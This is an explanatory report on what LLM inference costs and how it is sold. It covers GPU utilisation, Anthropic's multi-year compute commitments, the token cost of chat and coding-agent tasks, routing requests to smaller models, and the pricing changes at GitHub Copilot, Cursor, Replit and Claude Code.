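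The same reasoning gives a "loss length", the answer length beyond which a request costs more than it earns. Batching doesn't lower the cost of reading each user's cache, so the loss length stays finite even with an unlimited batch. For Llama 3 70B on H100s at $2 an hour, sold at the 90 cents per million tokens that Fireworks charged in 2024, the loss length is about 33,000 tokens at the chip's full memory bandwidth. A model with a cache one-tenth the size could write ten times as much before the request lost money. Adding GPUs speeds up the answer but shortens the loss length, because the server's cost rises in proportion to the number of GPUs and the speed rises by less.

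Feng and colleagues also mixed long requests with ordinary chat traffic. The ordinary requests slowed down only slightly, but when 1 percent of requests were very long, the long ones kept the server busy about 100 times as long as the ordinary ones did. For most of that time, the server was generating text for a handful of users, at a small fraction of its normal output. A busy service would probably lose much less, because new short requests would use the spare capacity. A quiet one would pay for nearly the whole server to finish a few answers.

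### Filling the quiet hours

Providers try to sell or use GPU time when few customers are awake, mainly by offering batch processing at half price. Once a company has paid for a GPU-hour, running a job in it costs little more than the electricity, so nearly the whole batch fee goes towards the rent.

Off-peak prices work the same way for customers who can choose when to send their requests. For part of 2025, DeepSeek cut its prices by 50 to 75 percent, depending on the model, between 12:30 and 8:30 a.m. Beijing time.

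A company that also trains models can use idle serving GPUs for research. In an account of its service from early 2025, DeepSeek described moving servers to research and training at night. Over one day, an average of about 227 servers were answering requests, with a peak of 278. If the company had kept all 278 on that job all day, about 18 percent of the capacity would have gone unused. That figure doesn't include any spare capacity on the servers that were answering requests.

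Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic spent years building software that decides which jobs run on which of its suppliers' chips. Few utilisation figures are published for the big commercial services, so outside estimates of their costs are uncertain. An analyst who assumes 80 percent utilisation when the true figure is 40 percent will put the cost per token at half its real level.

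### Paying for capacity years ahead

The largest AI companies reserve computing power years before they know how many customers they will have. Like the online store with its underused GPU, they risk paying for capacity they don't need, but over a decade or more.

Anthropic's compute commitments are the best documented, because the company published its S-1, the filing American companies make before selling shares to the public, in October 2026 and amended it twice in November. Press reports give totals from about $518 billion to over $900 billion because they use different versions of the filing and count different contracts. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* carries a Reuters report on a confidential draft from September. Forlini and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, used the October filing. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings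 to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, covers the November 2 amendment, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) covers the November 10 amendment.

| Total | Reported by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | KSL | Six partners: Google $111.1bn, Amazon $110bn, Microsoft $31.4bn, Broadcom equipment leases $161.2bn, xAI up to $84.5bn, AMD over $20bn |
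| $542–567 billion | Forlini | $417bn of contracts starting in 2026 and 2027, plus $125–150bn of capacity starting between 2028 and 2031 |
| Up to $750 billion | Kahn | At least $475bn of cloud purchases, plus leases of chips |
| $895.4 billion | Rijo | All purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after September 30 |
| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | The same, a week later |

The last two totals are the most complete, and nearly all of the money in them is for computing. Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. The rest is due through 2045.

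Anthropic owes much of this money whether or not it uses the capacity. The minimums are $121.3 billion to Google by 2033, $110 billion to Amazon by 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft by 2033, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. It can leave the Amazon and Microsoft contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them, but it can drop capacity that Microsoft never delivers.

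In the September draft, about 80 percent of the $518 billion was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, which matches the combined share of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and the Broadcom leases. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that in the November amendment, $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion, or 24 percent, depended on conditions or came with a right to terminate. The other 76 percent or so was firmly committed. Some conditions concern the supplier. For example, $34.9 billion of the contract with Lambda, a cloud company, ends if Lambda can't secure a lease on its building.

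The firm share may be lower than 76 percent because either side can cancel Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX, which now owns xAI, on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. The contracts were worth $1.25 billion a month in May 2026, according to the SpaceX filing that Willison (2026) quotes. By the autumn they had grown to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. They don't seem to be included in the $213.8 billion, because only $4.3 billion of that falls due by September 2027, which is less than two months of SpaceX's fee.

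Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that a July presentation put OpenAI's computing and infrastructure costs at about $856 billion from 2026 to 2030. In February OpenAI had told investors about $600 billion, though that figure may have covered computing alone. Partners such as data-centre builders finance much of the construction. The $856 billion is a spending plan, so it includes purchases that OpenAI hasn't yet contracted for and could still drop. The nearest Anthropic equivalent, the $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030, counts only signed contracts.

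### Committing early or renting late

Committing to computing capacity early saves money if the capacity gets used, because long contracts have lower rates than short ones. Suppose a company expects $100 million of revenue next year and needs $40 million of computing to earn it. It can commit to that capacity now, or wait and rent only what it needs at a price 50 percent higher. In the last row of the table, the company that committed early needs more capacity than it reserved and rents the rest at the higher price.

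| Revenue | Gross margin if it commits | Gross margin if it waits |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20% | 40% |
| $67 million | 40% | 40% |
| $100 million | 60% | 40% |
| $150 million | 53% | 40% |

A long-term contract is cheaper than short-term rental if the company uses more than two-thirds of the GPU capacity it reserved. In general, the break-even utilisation is the long-term price divided by the short-term price. If short-term prices rise relative to long-term prices, the company can leave more of its reserved capacity idle before the contract becomes the more expensive option.

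In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic used $5.0 billion of short-term computing, which it said cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its long contracts. Its computing costs rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic was the unnamed customer that paid SpaceX about $5.0 billion that quarter. Anthropic plans to replace short-term capacity with cheaper leased chips as its own dedicated data centres open.

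A company that waits to rent capacity may also find none available, as buyers did in the spring of 2026. Anthropic told investors that demand for advanced AI would probably exceed supply and be "limited principally by the availability of compute". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that buying too little capacity would send customers to competitors, while buying too much could leave the company unable to pay for it. He said Anthropic plans around a growth forecast near the 10th percentile, meaning it expects to beat that forecast about nine times out of ten.

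The early commitments have worked well so far. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, notes that computing cost Anthropic about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55 percent of it a year later, because revenue grew faster than the bills it had agreed to in advance. If revenue fell, those fixed bills would take up a larger share of it. At third-quarter spending, a 20 percent drop in revenue would raise computing's share from 58 percent to about 73 percent.

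Anthropic's commitments to its suppliers are much stronger than its customers' commitments to it. According to Kahn, about 80 percent of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been offering lower token prices to customers who sign multi-year contracts with fixed minimums. In June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than a sixth of its computing bill for the following year.

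Anthropic could survive a year without revenue growth. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, it would total about $68 billion over twelve months, slightly less than the $70.7 billion due to suppliers, but the company also held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments. The following years are riskier because the remaining $381 billion due by the end of 2030 averages about $117 billion a year, 1.7 times the current rate of revenue. Even the cautious forecast therefore depends on much more growth.

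Rents could also keep falling, as they did in November 2026, while Anthropic's long leases keep it paying the old rates. Anthropic can cut part of its bill by ending its SpaceX contracts, but SpaceX can end them too, and would have most reason to do so when chips are scarce and Anthropic's replacement capacity isn't ready.

Some suppliers share the risk by lending to Anthropic or buying its shares. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion of further financing through 2030, but part of it depends on Anthropic reaching revenue targets. If Anthropic misses them, Google can delay that part when unused capacity is hardest for Anthropic to pay for.

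## What does one task cost, and how large a model can a product afford?

Long contracts for computing pay off only if customers' tasks bring in more revenue than their tokens cost. Customers pay for an answered question or a fixed bug, so a company has to convert its cost per token into a cost per task. Task lengths vary by a factor of thousands, far more than GPU prices do.

### Tokens per task

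Chat replies are short. Feng and colleagues found that 99 percent of replies in public collections of chatbot conversations were under 4,000 tokens. Prompts are usually much longer than replies. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 6.12 billion requests that one commercial inference platform handled between April 2025 and April 2026. Its totals work out to about 5,850 input tokens and 410 output tokens per request, though that average mixes chat with coding agents. *State of AI* (2026), which covers 100 trillion tokens on the model marketplace OpenRouter, found that the average request grew from under 2,000 tokens in late 2023 to over 5,400 in late 2025, and that programming prompts were three to four times as long as general ones.

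Reasoning can add thousands of output tokens. In *TRACE* (2026), the average reasoning text ran from 503 tokens for gpt-oss-120b to 5,199 for Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Length depends on the questions as well as the model: DeepSeek-R1 averaged 2,773 tokens in one experiment and 3,903 in another. Hard problems take far more. *OEIS-Equiv* (2026) tested models at their highest reasoning setting on proving that pieces of code were equivalent. The median answer ranged from 60,800 to 114,000 tokens across models, and nearly all the proofs failed.

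The cost of a task that uses search depends on how much the model reads. *MedProbeBench* (2026) reports costs of 0.2 to 15 cents per task, before search fees, for models that wrote medical guidelines with a search tool. In *GISA* (2026), agents that browsed the web to answer questions cost between 10 cents and $1.72 per question, and some read more than 500,000 input tokens per question.

Three other sources counted tokens over longer tasks. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025) tested GPT-5 on research-level physics problems, with web search and a tool for running code. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026) describes agents that search for sources and write a cited report of about 940 words. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. The table gives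 averages and prices the platform request at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

| Task | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| One platform request (Nixon and colleagues) | 5,850 | 410 | 2.4 cents |
| Physics problem with tools (*Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*) | 331,000 (88% cached) | 12,900 | $0.58 |
| Cited research report (*RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026*) | 700,000 (53% cached) | 10,500 | $2.82 |
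| Coding session (Zhu and colleagues) | 12.9 million (96% cached) | 44,000 | $9.70 |

The coding session uses about 2,000 times as many tokens as the platform request. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a gap of the same order of magnitude. Agents fixing bugs used about 1,200 times as many tokens as conversations about code.

An average doesn't show how widely costs vary between users. The median coding session cost 61 cents, one in ten cost more than $13.40, and one in a hundred cost more than $178. That top 1 percent therefore accounted for at least 18 percent of all spending. Updated figures on SyFI's *TraceLab* site, run by the same research group, put the median at 79 cents and the mean at $11.80. These developers mostly built research software and may not be typical. Anthropic reports that its business customers spend an average of about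 $13 per developer per active day, and that 90 percent of users stay below $30.

The cost of the same task can vary a lot from run to run. Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times each on 500 real bug reports. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases it used 30 times as many tokens. Human judgement of difficulty helped only a little in predicting token use, since 6.7 percent of the bugs that experts expected to fix within 15 minutes took more tokens than the average bug rated at over an hour. The models' predictions of their own usage were also poor, and nearly always too low. A company that charges a fixed price per task therefore has to cover its losses on expensive runs with the profit from cheap ones.

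### Tasks per GPU-hour

For tasks that consist mostly of output, the conversion is a division:

tasks per GPU-hour = tokens per GPU-hour ÷ tokens per task

The 4-bit Llama 70B example had a ceiling of 688 tokens a second on one H100, or 2.48 million an hour. If the GPU rents for $2 an hour:

| Tokens per task | Tasks per GPU-hour | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,480 | $0.0008 |
| 10,000 | 248 | $0.008 |
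| 100,000 | 25 | $0.08 |

At 25 percent utilisation, the shortest task still costs only a third of a cent, but the longest costs 32 cents.

The 8-cent estimate also assumes that the GPU is serving 16 requests of 8,192 tokens each. The cache for one 100,000-token answer would eventually fill most of the GPU's free memory. If the request has the GPU to itself, each pass reads about 51 gigabytes on average and takes about 15 milliseconds, so the answer takes 26 minutes and costs about 85 cents. A larger cluster would spread part of that cost over more users.

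### Why agents cost more than their transcripts suggest

In each turn, an agent calls a tool such as a file search and adds the result to the history that it resends in the next turn. Over a whole session, the input adds up to:

input tokens processed = tokens added per turn × turns × (turns + 1) ÷ 2

Suppose an agent takes 100 turns and each adds 2,000 tokens. The finished transcript has 200,000 tokens, but the model has processed 10.1 million because it rereads the transcript on every turn. At $3 per million input tokens, that costs $30.30. Prompt caching makes the rereading cheaper. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the 200,000 new tokens cost 60 cents and the 9.9 million reread tokens cost $2.97, for a total of $3.57.

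The $3 price is illustrative, but it matches what Anthropic charged for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June 2026. This session costs almost the same on Fable 5.2 at its current price, because Anthropic charges only 20 cents per million tokens for that model's cached text, a fortieth of the input price.

| Model | Input price per million | Cached price per million | Session without caching | Session with caching |
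|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (June 2026) | $1 | $0.10 | $10.10 | $1.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (June 2026) | $3 | $0.30 | $30.30 | $3.57 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (current) | $8 | $0.20 | $80.80 | $3.58 |

These totals leave out the cost of the model's output and the fee for storing text in the cache. On Anthropic's rate card for Claude Mythos 5.1, storing text costs 25 percent more than ordinary input. If Fable 5.2 has the same surcharge and writes 500 tokens per turn, the session costs about $6.

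The example is close to real use. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, the context usually grew by 1,700 to 1,800 tokens per turn, and sessions averaged just over 80 turns. Rereading cached text made up 59.5 percent of the cost, new input 29.2 percent, and output 11.2 percent. New input took a larger share than in the example mainly because caches expire. By default, Anthropic's API keeps a cache for five minutes, so a developer who takes a longer break after the hundredth turn pays Sonnet's full price to process 200,000 tokens, or 60 cents instead of 6. In the recorded sessions, expired caches and other misses caused 3.8 times as much processing as text that was new to the session.

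Because rereading grows with the square of the number of turns, a session of 200 turns processes four times as many input tokens as one of 100. Splitting the 100 turns into two sessions of 50 halves the total, which is why Anthropic advises Claude Code users to clear the history between unrelated tasks. But deleting text that the agent still needs can raise the cost. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4 percent of the tokens returned by tools raised the bill by 6.8 percent, because the agent took extra turns to find the missing information again.

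### Value, price and cost

A product can pay for its computing only if two conditions hold:

value of the task to the customer > price

price × (1 − gross margin) ≥ cost of the task

A $20 monthly plan with a 70 percent gross margin leaves $6 a month for tokens. That covers 1.7 of the $3.57 sessions, about ten sessions at the recorded median of 61 cents, or less than half of one at the 90th percentile.

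The value of a task is harder to measure. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) values a user's time at the average American wage of $33.54 an hour. The table applies that wage to the assumed time savings on three tasks. It also shows the lowest price at which a seller of each model's output would earn a 70 percent margin. The coding session is the 100-turn example, including output and cache storage.

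| Task | Value of the time saved | Lowest price with Haiku 4.5 | Lowest price with Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code suggestion, 2,000 tokens in and 20 out, saves one second | 0.9 cents | 0.7 cents | 5.6 cents |
| Support answer, 1,000 in and 300 out, saves three minutes | $1.68 | 0.8 cents | 6.7 cents |
| Coding session, saves one hour | $33.54 | $5 | $20 |

The large model is too expensive only for code suggestions. Each suggestion costs little but saves very little, and a programmer may trigger hundreds a day. A support answer costs about the same but could save enough to justify almost any model. A coding session costs hundreds of times more and is still worth buying if it saves an hour.

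Customers seldom pay the full value of their time because competitors offer similar tools. Twenty coding sessions a month would be worth $670 to this customer, but the plan brings in $20, so the price limits the choice of model long before the value does. The value may be rising. In a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic used freelance job postings to estimate that the typical task became about 25 percent more valuable between October 2025 and April 2026. Those postings reflect what people pay other people for such work, which only loosely indicates what they would pay for an AI tool.

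### From a monthly price to a model size

The second condition also gives the most that a company can spend on each token:

largest affordable cost per million tokens = monthly price × (1 − gross margin) ÷ millions of tokens used per month

For models of similar design that run at similar speeds, cost per token rises roughly in proportion to size. In Erdil's cost model, Llama 3 70B costs 27 cents per million output tokens at $2 per GPU-hour, which gives a rough limit on size:

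largest model ≈ 70 billion parameters × affordable cost × utilisation ÷ 27 cents

For the $20 plan with a 70 percent margin:

| Use per month | Tokens | Affordable cost per million | Largest model, GPUs always busy | Largest model, 25% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 320 requests of the platform's average size | 2 million | $3.00 | 780 billion | 190 billion |
| 20 web searches of 500,000 tokens each | 10 million | $0.60 | 160 billion | 40 billion |
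| 20 coding sessions of 100 turns | 202 million | $0.03 | 8 billion | 2 billion |

The company can afford a model twice as large if the customer's use halves or the price doubles. Accepting a gross margin of 40 percent instead of 70 has the same effect, because it raises the token budget from $6 to $12.

The rule is much too strict for agents because it treats every token as generated, when most of a coding session is cached text. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of Qwen3.5 on such sessions at 0.7 cents per million tokens, which becomes 2.8 cents at 25 percent utilisation. That is just inside the 3-cent limit, for a model about 50 times larger than the table allows. The rule can also be too generous if a company counts only active parameters, as the high cost of DeepSeek-V3 in Erdil's model showed. A company choosing a model should use the formula to find the cost it can afford, then compare that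 with a measured cost for its own kind of work.

Buying tokens from a model developer changes the result again, because the price includes the developer's margin. Twenty of the $6 sessions on Fable 5.2 would cost $120, while the token budget is $6.

### Paying for failed attempts

A failed attempt uses tokens but gives the customer nothing, so the useful figure is the cost per success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the company retries until one works, it needs 1 ÷ p attempts on average, and all but the last of them fail:

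cost per success = cost of a successful attempt + ((1 − p) ÷ p) × cost of a failed attempt

Failed attempts tend to cost more than successful ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared four coding agents on bugs that needed changes in several places, and failed repairs cost 1.3 to 5.4 times as much as successful ones. If a successful attempt costs $1, a failed one costs $3 and 60 percent of attempts succeed, the total cost per success is $3, three times the cost of a successful attempt alone.

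Bai and colleagues give a likely reason. The most expensive runs on a given bug repeatedly viewed and edited the same files, and they were no more likely to succeed than mid-priced runs. The models also rarely gave up. Kimi K2 used about 2 million more tokens on bugs that all eight models failed to fix than on bugs that all of them fixed, while GPT-5 used under half a million more. A spending cap per task would stop some of this waste but also cut off a few slow runs that were about to succeed.

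A low price per token therefore doesn't guarantee a low cost per task. Kimi K2 used over 1.5 million more tokens per bug than GPT-5 and had the lowest accuracy of the eight. Cost also depends on the software around the model and on how users describe the task. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* cites a comparison in which the cost of one finished feature varied about 2.5-fold between agent programs running the same model. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), replacing a full specification of a coding task with a short prose description raised spending on tokens by 29.7 percent.

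### Sending easy requests to smaller models

Companies can lower the cost per success by using an expensive model only where a cheap one fails. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) describes an early version, FrugalGPT (2023), which tries models in sequence and stops when a cheaper one gives an adequate answer. If the small model costs s per request, the large one costs L, and the small model solves a share p of the requests, the average cost is:

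s + (1 − p) × L

Trying a small model first and sending only its failures to a large one saves money if the share of requests the small model solves is greater than its cost per request divided by the large model's. Haiku 4.5's prices are an eighth of Fable 5.2's, so trying Haiku first saves money if it solves more than 12.5 percent of requests. If it solves 60 percent, the bill falls by 47 percent. This assumes that both models use the same number of tokens and that checking an answer is free.

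Many requests do seem easy enough for a small model. *LLMRank* (2025) used RouterBench, a collection of about 35,000 questions with answers from 11 models, and found that models under 20 billion parameters were the best choice for 52.8 percent of the questions. But that choice was made after the answers had been marked, and two-thirds of the questions came from two multiple-choice tests, so the result is weak evidence about long coding tasks.

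Picking the right model in advance is hard. *When LLM Routers Overpay* (2026) examines routers that waste money by favoring strong models. Sun and colleagues tested a related choice, the "reasoning effort" setting, which controls how much a model thinks before it acts. Models that chose their own effort from the task description did not consistently do better than random choice.

Raising the effort only after a failure worked better. Sun and colleagues ran eight models at their lowest effort and retried at the highest effort only when the benchmark's grader rejected the result. On all four benchmarks, every model solved at least as many tasks this way as it did when always using the highest effort. The median saving, counting both attempts, was 25.3 percent on competition mathematics, 41.5 percent on graduate-level science questions and 15.5 percent on a set of software engineering tasks.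 On Terminal-Bench, where agents work in a command line, costs fell for four models and rose for the other four. The table shows three of the models whose costs fell, with the cost per solved task calculated from Sun and colleagues' results.

| Model | Solved at highest effort | Solved with low effort first | Change in cost | Change in cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 83.0% | 88.6% | −17.4% | −23% |
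| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.1% | 83.0% | −8.7% | −16% |
| Kimi K3 | 73.0% | 84.3% | −30.5% | −40% |

Part of this gain comes from the second attempt. The highest-effort runs got only one try at each task, and a retry would have raised their scores too. The grader also had access to the right answer, which a real product usually lacks. Automated tests can check some code, but the online store has no such test for its support bot, so a wrong answer from a small model goes straight to the shopper.

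The savings are still plausible, because high effort wastes a lot of money on easy tasks. On software tasks that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every setting, the average cost rose from 27 cents at low effort to $1.24 at "xhigh", the second-highest setting named in the study, as the number of model calls nearly doubled. Turning reasoning off didn't reliably save money. With reasoning off, a smaller model, GPT-5.6-luna, made 21.5 calls per task instead of 5.4 and cost 4.6 times as much as at low effort.

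Switching models in the middle of a session, like switching to fast mode, means paying the full input price for the history again. Moving a 200,000-token session from Haiku to Fable 5.2 costs at least $1.60 before any output. It's usually cheaper to choose a model at the start of a task, or to give a small model a separate piece of work with a short history. Anthropic recommends the second approach for simple subtasks in Claude Code.

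## How do companies building on these models price usage, and what margins do they earn?

Most users of AI products never see a token price. A programmer pays $10 or $20 a month for a coding assistant, and the company selling it pays a model developer such as Anthropic for every token the programmer uses. Many of these companies first charged everyone the same price, with loose usage limits, and some lost money on their heaviest users.

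### Why a flat price breaks down

Suppose a coding tool has 100 subscribers who each pay $20 a month. The mix of users here is invented.

| Subscribers | Token cost per person | Revenue | Total cost | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 light users | $3 | $1,200 | $180 | $1,020 |
| 30 regular users | $12 | $600 | $360 | $240 |
| 9 heavy users | $60 | $180 | $540 | −$360 |
| 1 who runs agents day and night | $1,000 | $20 | $1,000 | −$980 |
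| All 100 | | $2,000 | $2,080 | −$80 |

The light and regular users alone would give the company a gross margin of 70 percent, which is normal for software. Including the other ten users turns that into a loss of 4 percent. Gyms also sell flat memberships and rely on people who rarely come, but one member can't use 300 times as much equipment as another.

Real coding tools are probably harder to make a profit on than this example. Developers at Anthropic's business customers use an average of $13 of tokens per active day, or $260 over 20 working days, which is thirteen times the price of the plan in the table.

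The mix of customers also tends to get worse. If a competitor starts charging by use, light users can save money by leaving, while heavy users have good reason to stay. Losing 30 of the 60 light users would leave the company with $1,400 of revenue and $1,990 of costs, a margin of minus 42 percent. It would have to charge over $28 to break even, which would drive out more of the light users, who cost only $3 each. Economists call this adverse selection, a familiar problem in insurance. An unlimited plan also encourages people to use more after they sign up, since another hour of agent work costs them nothing.

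If the company capped everyone at $20 of tokens and nobody left, its margin would be 63 percent. If it also let heavy users buy tokens beyond the cap at cost, gross profit would stay at $1,260 but revenue would rise to $3,340, so the margin would be only 38 percent. Reselling tokens at cost stops the losses, but the margin is lower than software investors are used to.

Flat prices hold up better where requests are short. At $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, someone who sends an office assistant 15 requests of average length every working day uses about $7.60 of tokens a month, which leaves a 62 percent margin on a $20 plan. Chat subscriptions have kept their flat prices too. According to *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了* (张, 2026), ChatGPT Plus has cost $20 a month since February 2023, and OpenAI has since added plans at $8 and at $100 to $200. Offering several tiers sorts customers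 roughly by how much they use, so usage varies less within each tier.

### GitHub Copilot: from flat price to credits

In 2022, Microsoft's code-hosting subsidiary GitHub began selling Copilot to the public for $10 a month, when it mostly suggested the next few lines of code. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2023 that Copilot had lost an average of more than $20 a month per user early that year, and as much as $80 on some users. If those losses came only from running the model, the gross margin was below minus 200 percent.

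GitHub later gave each plan a monthly allowance of "premium requests", with multipliers that made stronger models use up the allowance faster. This limited the number of requests but not their size. As agents took on longer jobs, a quick question and a coding session lasting several hours could cost the customer the same. In spring 2026, GitHub announced that it would end this system on June 1 because it was "no longer sustainable", and said it had absorbed much of the rising cost (GitHub, 2026).

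GitHub Copilot plans cost the same as before but now include credits worth exactly the monthly fee: $10 on Pro, $39 on Pro+, and $19 or $39 per user on the two business plans. GitHub charges input, output and cached tokens against these credits at each model's published API price. Short code completions don't use credits. Customers who ran out of premium requests could previously switch to a cheaper model. GitHub has removed that option, so customers who run out of credits have to buy more or wait for the next month. At the costs Zhu and colleagues recorded, $10 would have bought 16 coding sessions at the median or one at the average.

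Credits cap GitHub's cost per subscriber. But if GitHub paid the published price for its models, it would earn no gross profit on a customer who used every credit. Its margin has to come from unused credits and from getting the models for less than the published price.

Less of the allowance goes unused on the business plans, because companies can pool their employees' credits. If a company has 100 employees on the $19 plan, half might use $5 of tokens a month while the other half would use $33 if they could. With separate allowances, GitHub's cost at published prices would be $1,200, leaving $700 of the $1,900 it collects. With a pool, the heavier users could use the credits the others leave, and the cost would rise to the full $1,900. For June, July and August, GitHub also gave existing business customers more credits than they paid for, $30 on the $19 plan and $70 on the $39 plan.

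Customers with annual Pro and Pro+ subscriptions kept request-based pricing until their term ended, though GitHub raised their multipliers. In the weeks before the change, GitHub had also paused new self-service sign-ups for Copilot Business and tightened limits on individual plans, which suggests the cost was already hard for it to absorb.

### Cursor and Replit: new prices and refunds

Cursor, a code editor made by the startup Anysphere, had gone through the same change a year earlier. Its $20 Pro plan included 500 requests a month, and a request to one of Anthropic's Sonnet models counted as two, so a subscriber who used the full allowance on Sonnet got 250 requests at 8 cents each. An average request costs about 2.4 cents at Sonnet's prices, well below what the subscriber paid. In an explanation quoted in Willison's *5th July 2025*, Cursor wrote that most users' costs had stayed fairly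 constant but that the hardest requests cost "an order of magnitude more". At ten times the average, or 24 cents each, 250 Sonnet requests would cost about $60.

On June 16, 2025, Cursor replaced its request limit with a compute limit. Cursor's *Clarifying June 16 Pro Changes* explains that every Pro subscriber would get at least $20 of model use a month at API prices. Cursor also removed the cap on an agent's tool calls per request and gave subscribers unlimited use of "Auto", a setting in which Cursor picks the model. Auto gives the company some control over its costs, because it can send easy work to a cheap model. The same day, Cursor introduced a $200 plan, Ultra, with 20 times as much usage as Pro.

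Many Cursor subscribers didn't understand what they had bought, and some were charged unexpectedly. Cursor apologised in early July and offered full refunds for unexpected charges between June 16 and July 4. An annual subscriber in the forum thread *Clarifying Cursor Pro Pricing* complained that the old plan had offered 500 fast requests plus unlimited slow ones, while the new one came to just $20 of API usage. According to Cursor's *Pricing Megathread and Q&A*, existing customers could opt out and keep the request-based plan for the time being.

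As of September 2026, Cursor's individual plans still started at $20 and its team plan at $40 per user (Amplifying, 2026). ChangeRadar's *Cursor* (2026) lists a $60 plan with about three times Pro's usage and the $200 plan with about 20 times. If Pro still includes $20 of tokens, the $200 plan includes around $400 worth. Cursor can make money on that plan only if its own cost is well below the published API price or if most buyers use less than half of their allowance.

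Replit, which lets people build and host apps by describing them, used to charge 25 cents for each "checkpoint", a saved piece of work completed by its agent, and a large job could trigger several. In June 2025 the company emailed customers that it would instead charge one price per request, based on the effort involved. zahirbmirza (2025) posted the email in *Replit just changed their Pricing*. Small edits would usually cost less than 25 cents and big ones more. The simplest requests cost 6 cents, according to Plushcap's *Effort-Based Pricing Recap*, a summary of Replit's own post.

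Replit introduced effort-based pricing on June 18 for new users and on July 2 for existing ones. On July 11, a calculation error overcharged about 6 percent of paying users for a little over six hours. In its *Effort-Based Pricing Recap*, Replit promised to refund all of them and gave $10 in credits to everyone who had used the new pricing. Users disagreed about whether the new pricing was worse. In the forum thread *Really not a fan of "effort based pricing"*, one customer listed a charge of $1.04 for eight minutes of agent work, much of it spent fixing the agent's earlier mistakes. Another replied that the old system would have created four or five checkpoints in that time, for a total of $1.00 to $1.25.

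Sacra's *Metered Agent Pricing Drives Replit Revenue* credits usage-based pricing with much of Replit's growth, from about $2.7 million of annualised revenue in April 2024 to $70 million a year later. But Replit's agent was also new in late 2024, so these figures can't separate the effect of the pricing from that of a much more useful product. They do show that customers will accept usage-based pricing for a product they want.

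Replit has since brought back some free use for paying subscribers through Free Mode, which is meant for everyday work and has an allowance that resets every five hours, with a weekly cap. Its Core plan also includes $20 of credits a month for paid work, which is priced by effort. Replit asks for confirmation before a paid action starts and lets customers set a hard spending cap, which would have prevented most of the surprise charges of 2025.

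Amazon also had to refund subscription fees and extra usage charges after changing the prices of its coding tool, Kiro, in August 2025, and it reset all users' limits.

### Claude Code and weekly limits

Anthropic sells Claude Code both by the token and as part of flat subscriptions, which have a usage limit that resets every five hours. In July 2025, subscribers on the $200 plan complained that the tool was cutting them off after a few requests without explanation. Anthropic then announced weekly limits as well. According to Neowin's *Claude Code gets throttled as Anthropic rolls out fresh usage caps*, the company said it did so because some people kept the tool running in the background day and night, and one had used tens of thousands of dollars of tokens on a $200 subscription.

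Even if serving those tokens cost Anthropic only a tenth of the API price, $20,000 of usage would cost ten times the subscription.

The weekly limits took effect on August 28, 2025. Anthropic estimated that they would affect fewer than 5 percent of subscribers, according to ITdaily's *Anthropic rolls out new weekly rate limits for Claude Pro and Max*. VentureBeat reported that most subscribers on the $200 plan could expect 240 to 480 hours a week of Sonnet 4 and 24 to 40 hours of the more expensive Opus 4. Because a week has 168 hours, only people running several copies at once could reach the Sonnet limit. The Opus limit was about one working week, so a full-time programmer could reach it with a single copy.

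In April 2026, Anthropic's pricing page briefly dropped Claude Code from the $20 plan. Willison, who writes widely read notes on AI tools, was still writing a blog post about the change when the company reversed it. He called OpenAI's competing Codex a "much safer bet" and wanted a firm commitment that the $20 plan would keep Claude Code. Customers on flat plans seem to react more strongly to losing a feature than to a usage limit that most of them never reach.

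A few weeks later Anthropic moved in the other direction, raising the weekly limits by 50 percent from May 13 to July 19, 2026, according to its *Claude Code May–July 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026). The increase covered the Pro, Max and Team plans and some older Enterprise seats, but not Enterprise seats billed by consumption, which have no weekly allowance. So by the summer of 2026 Anthropic was selling flat-price plans with usage limits to individuals and small teams, and metered use to at least some of its largest customers.

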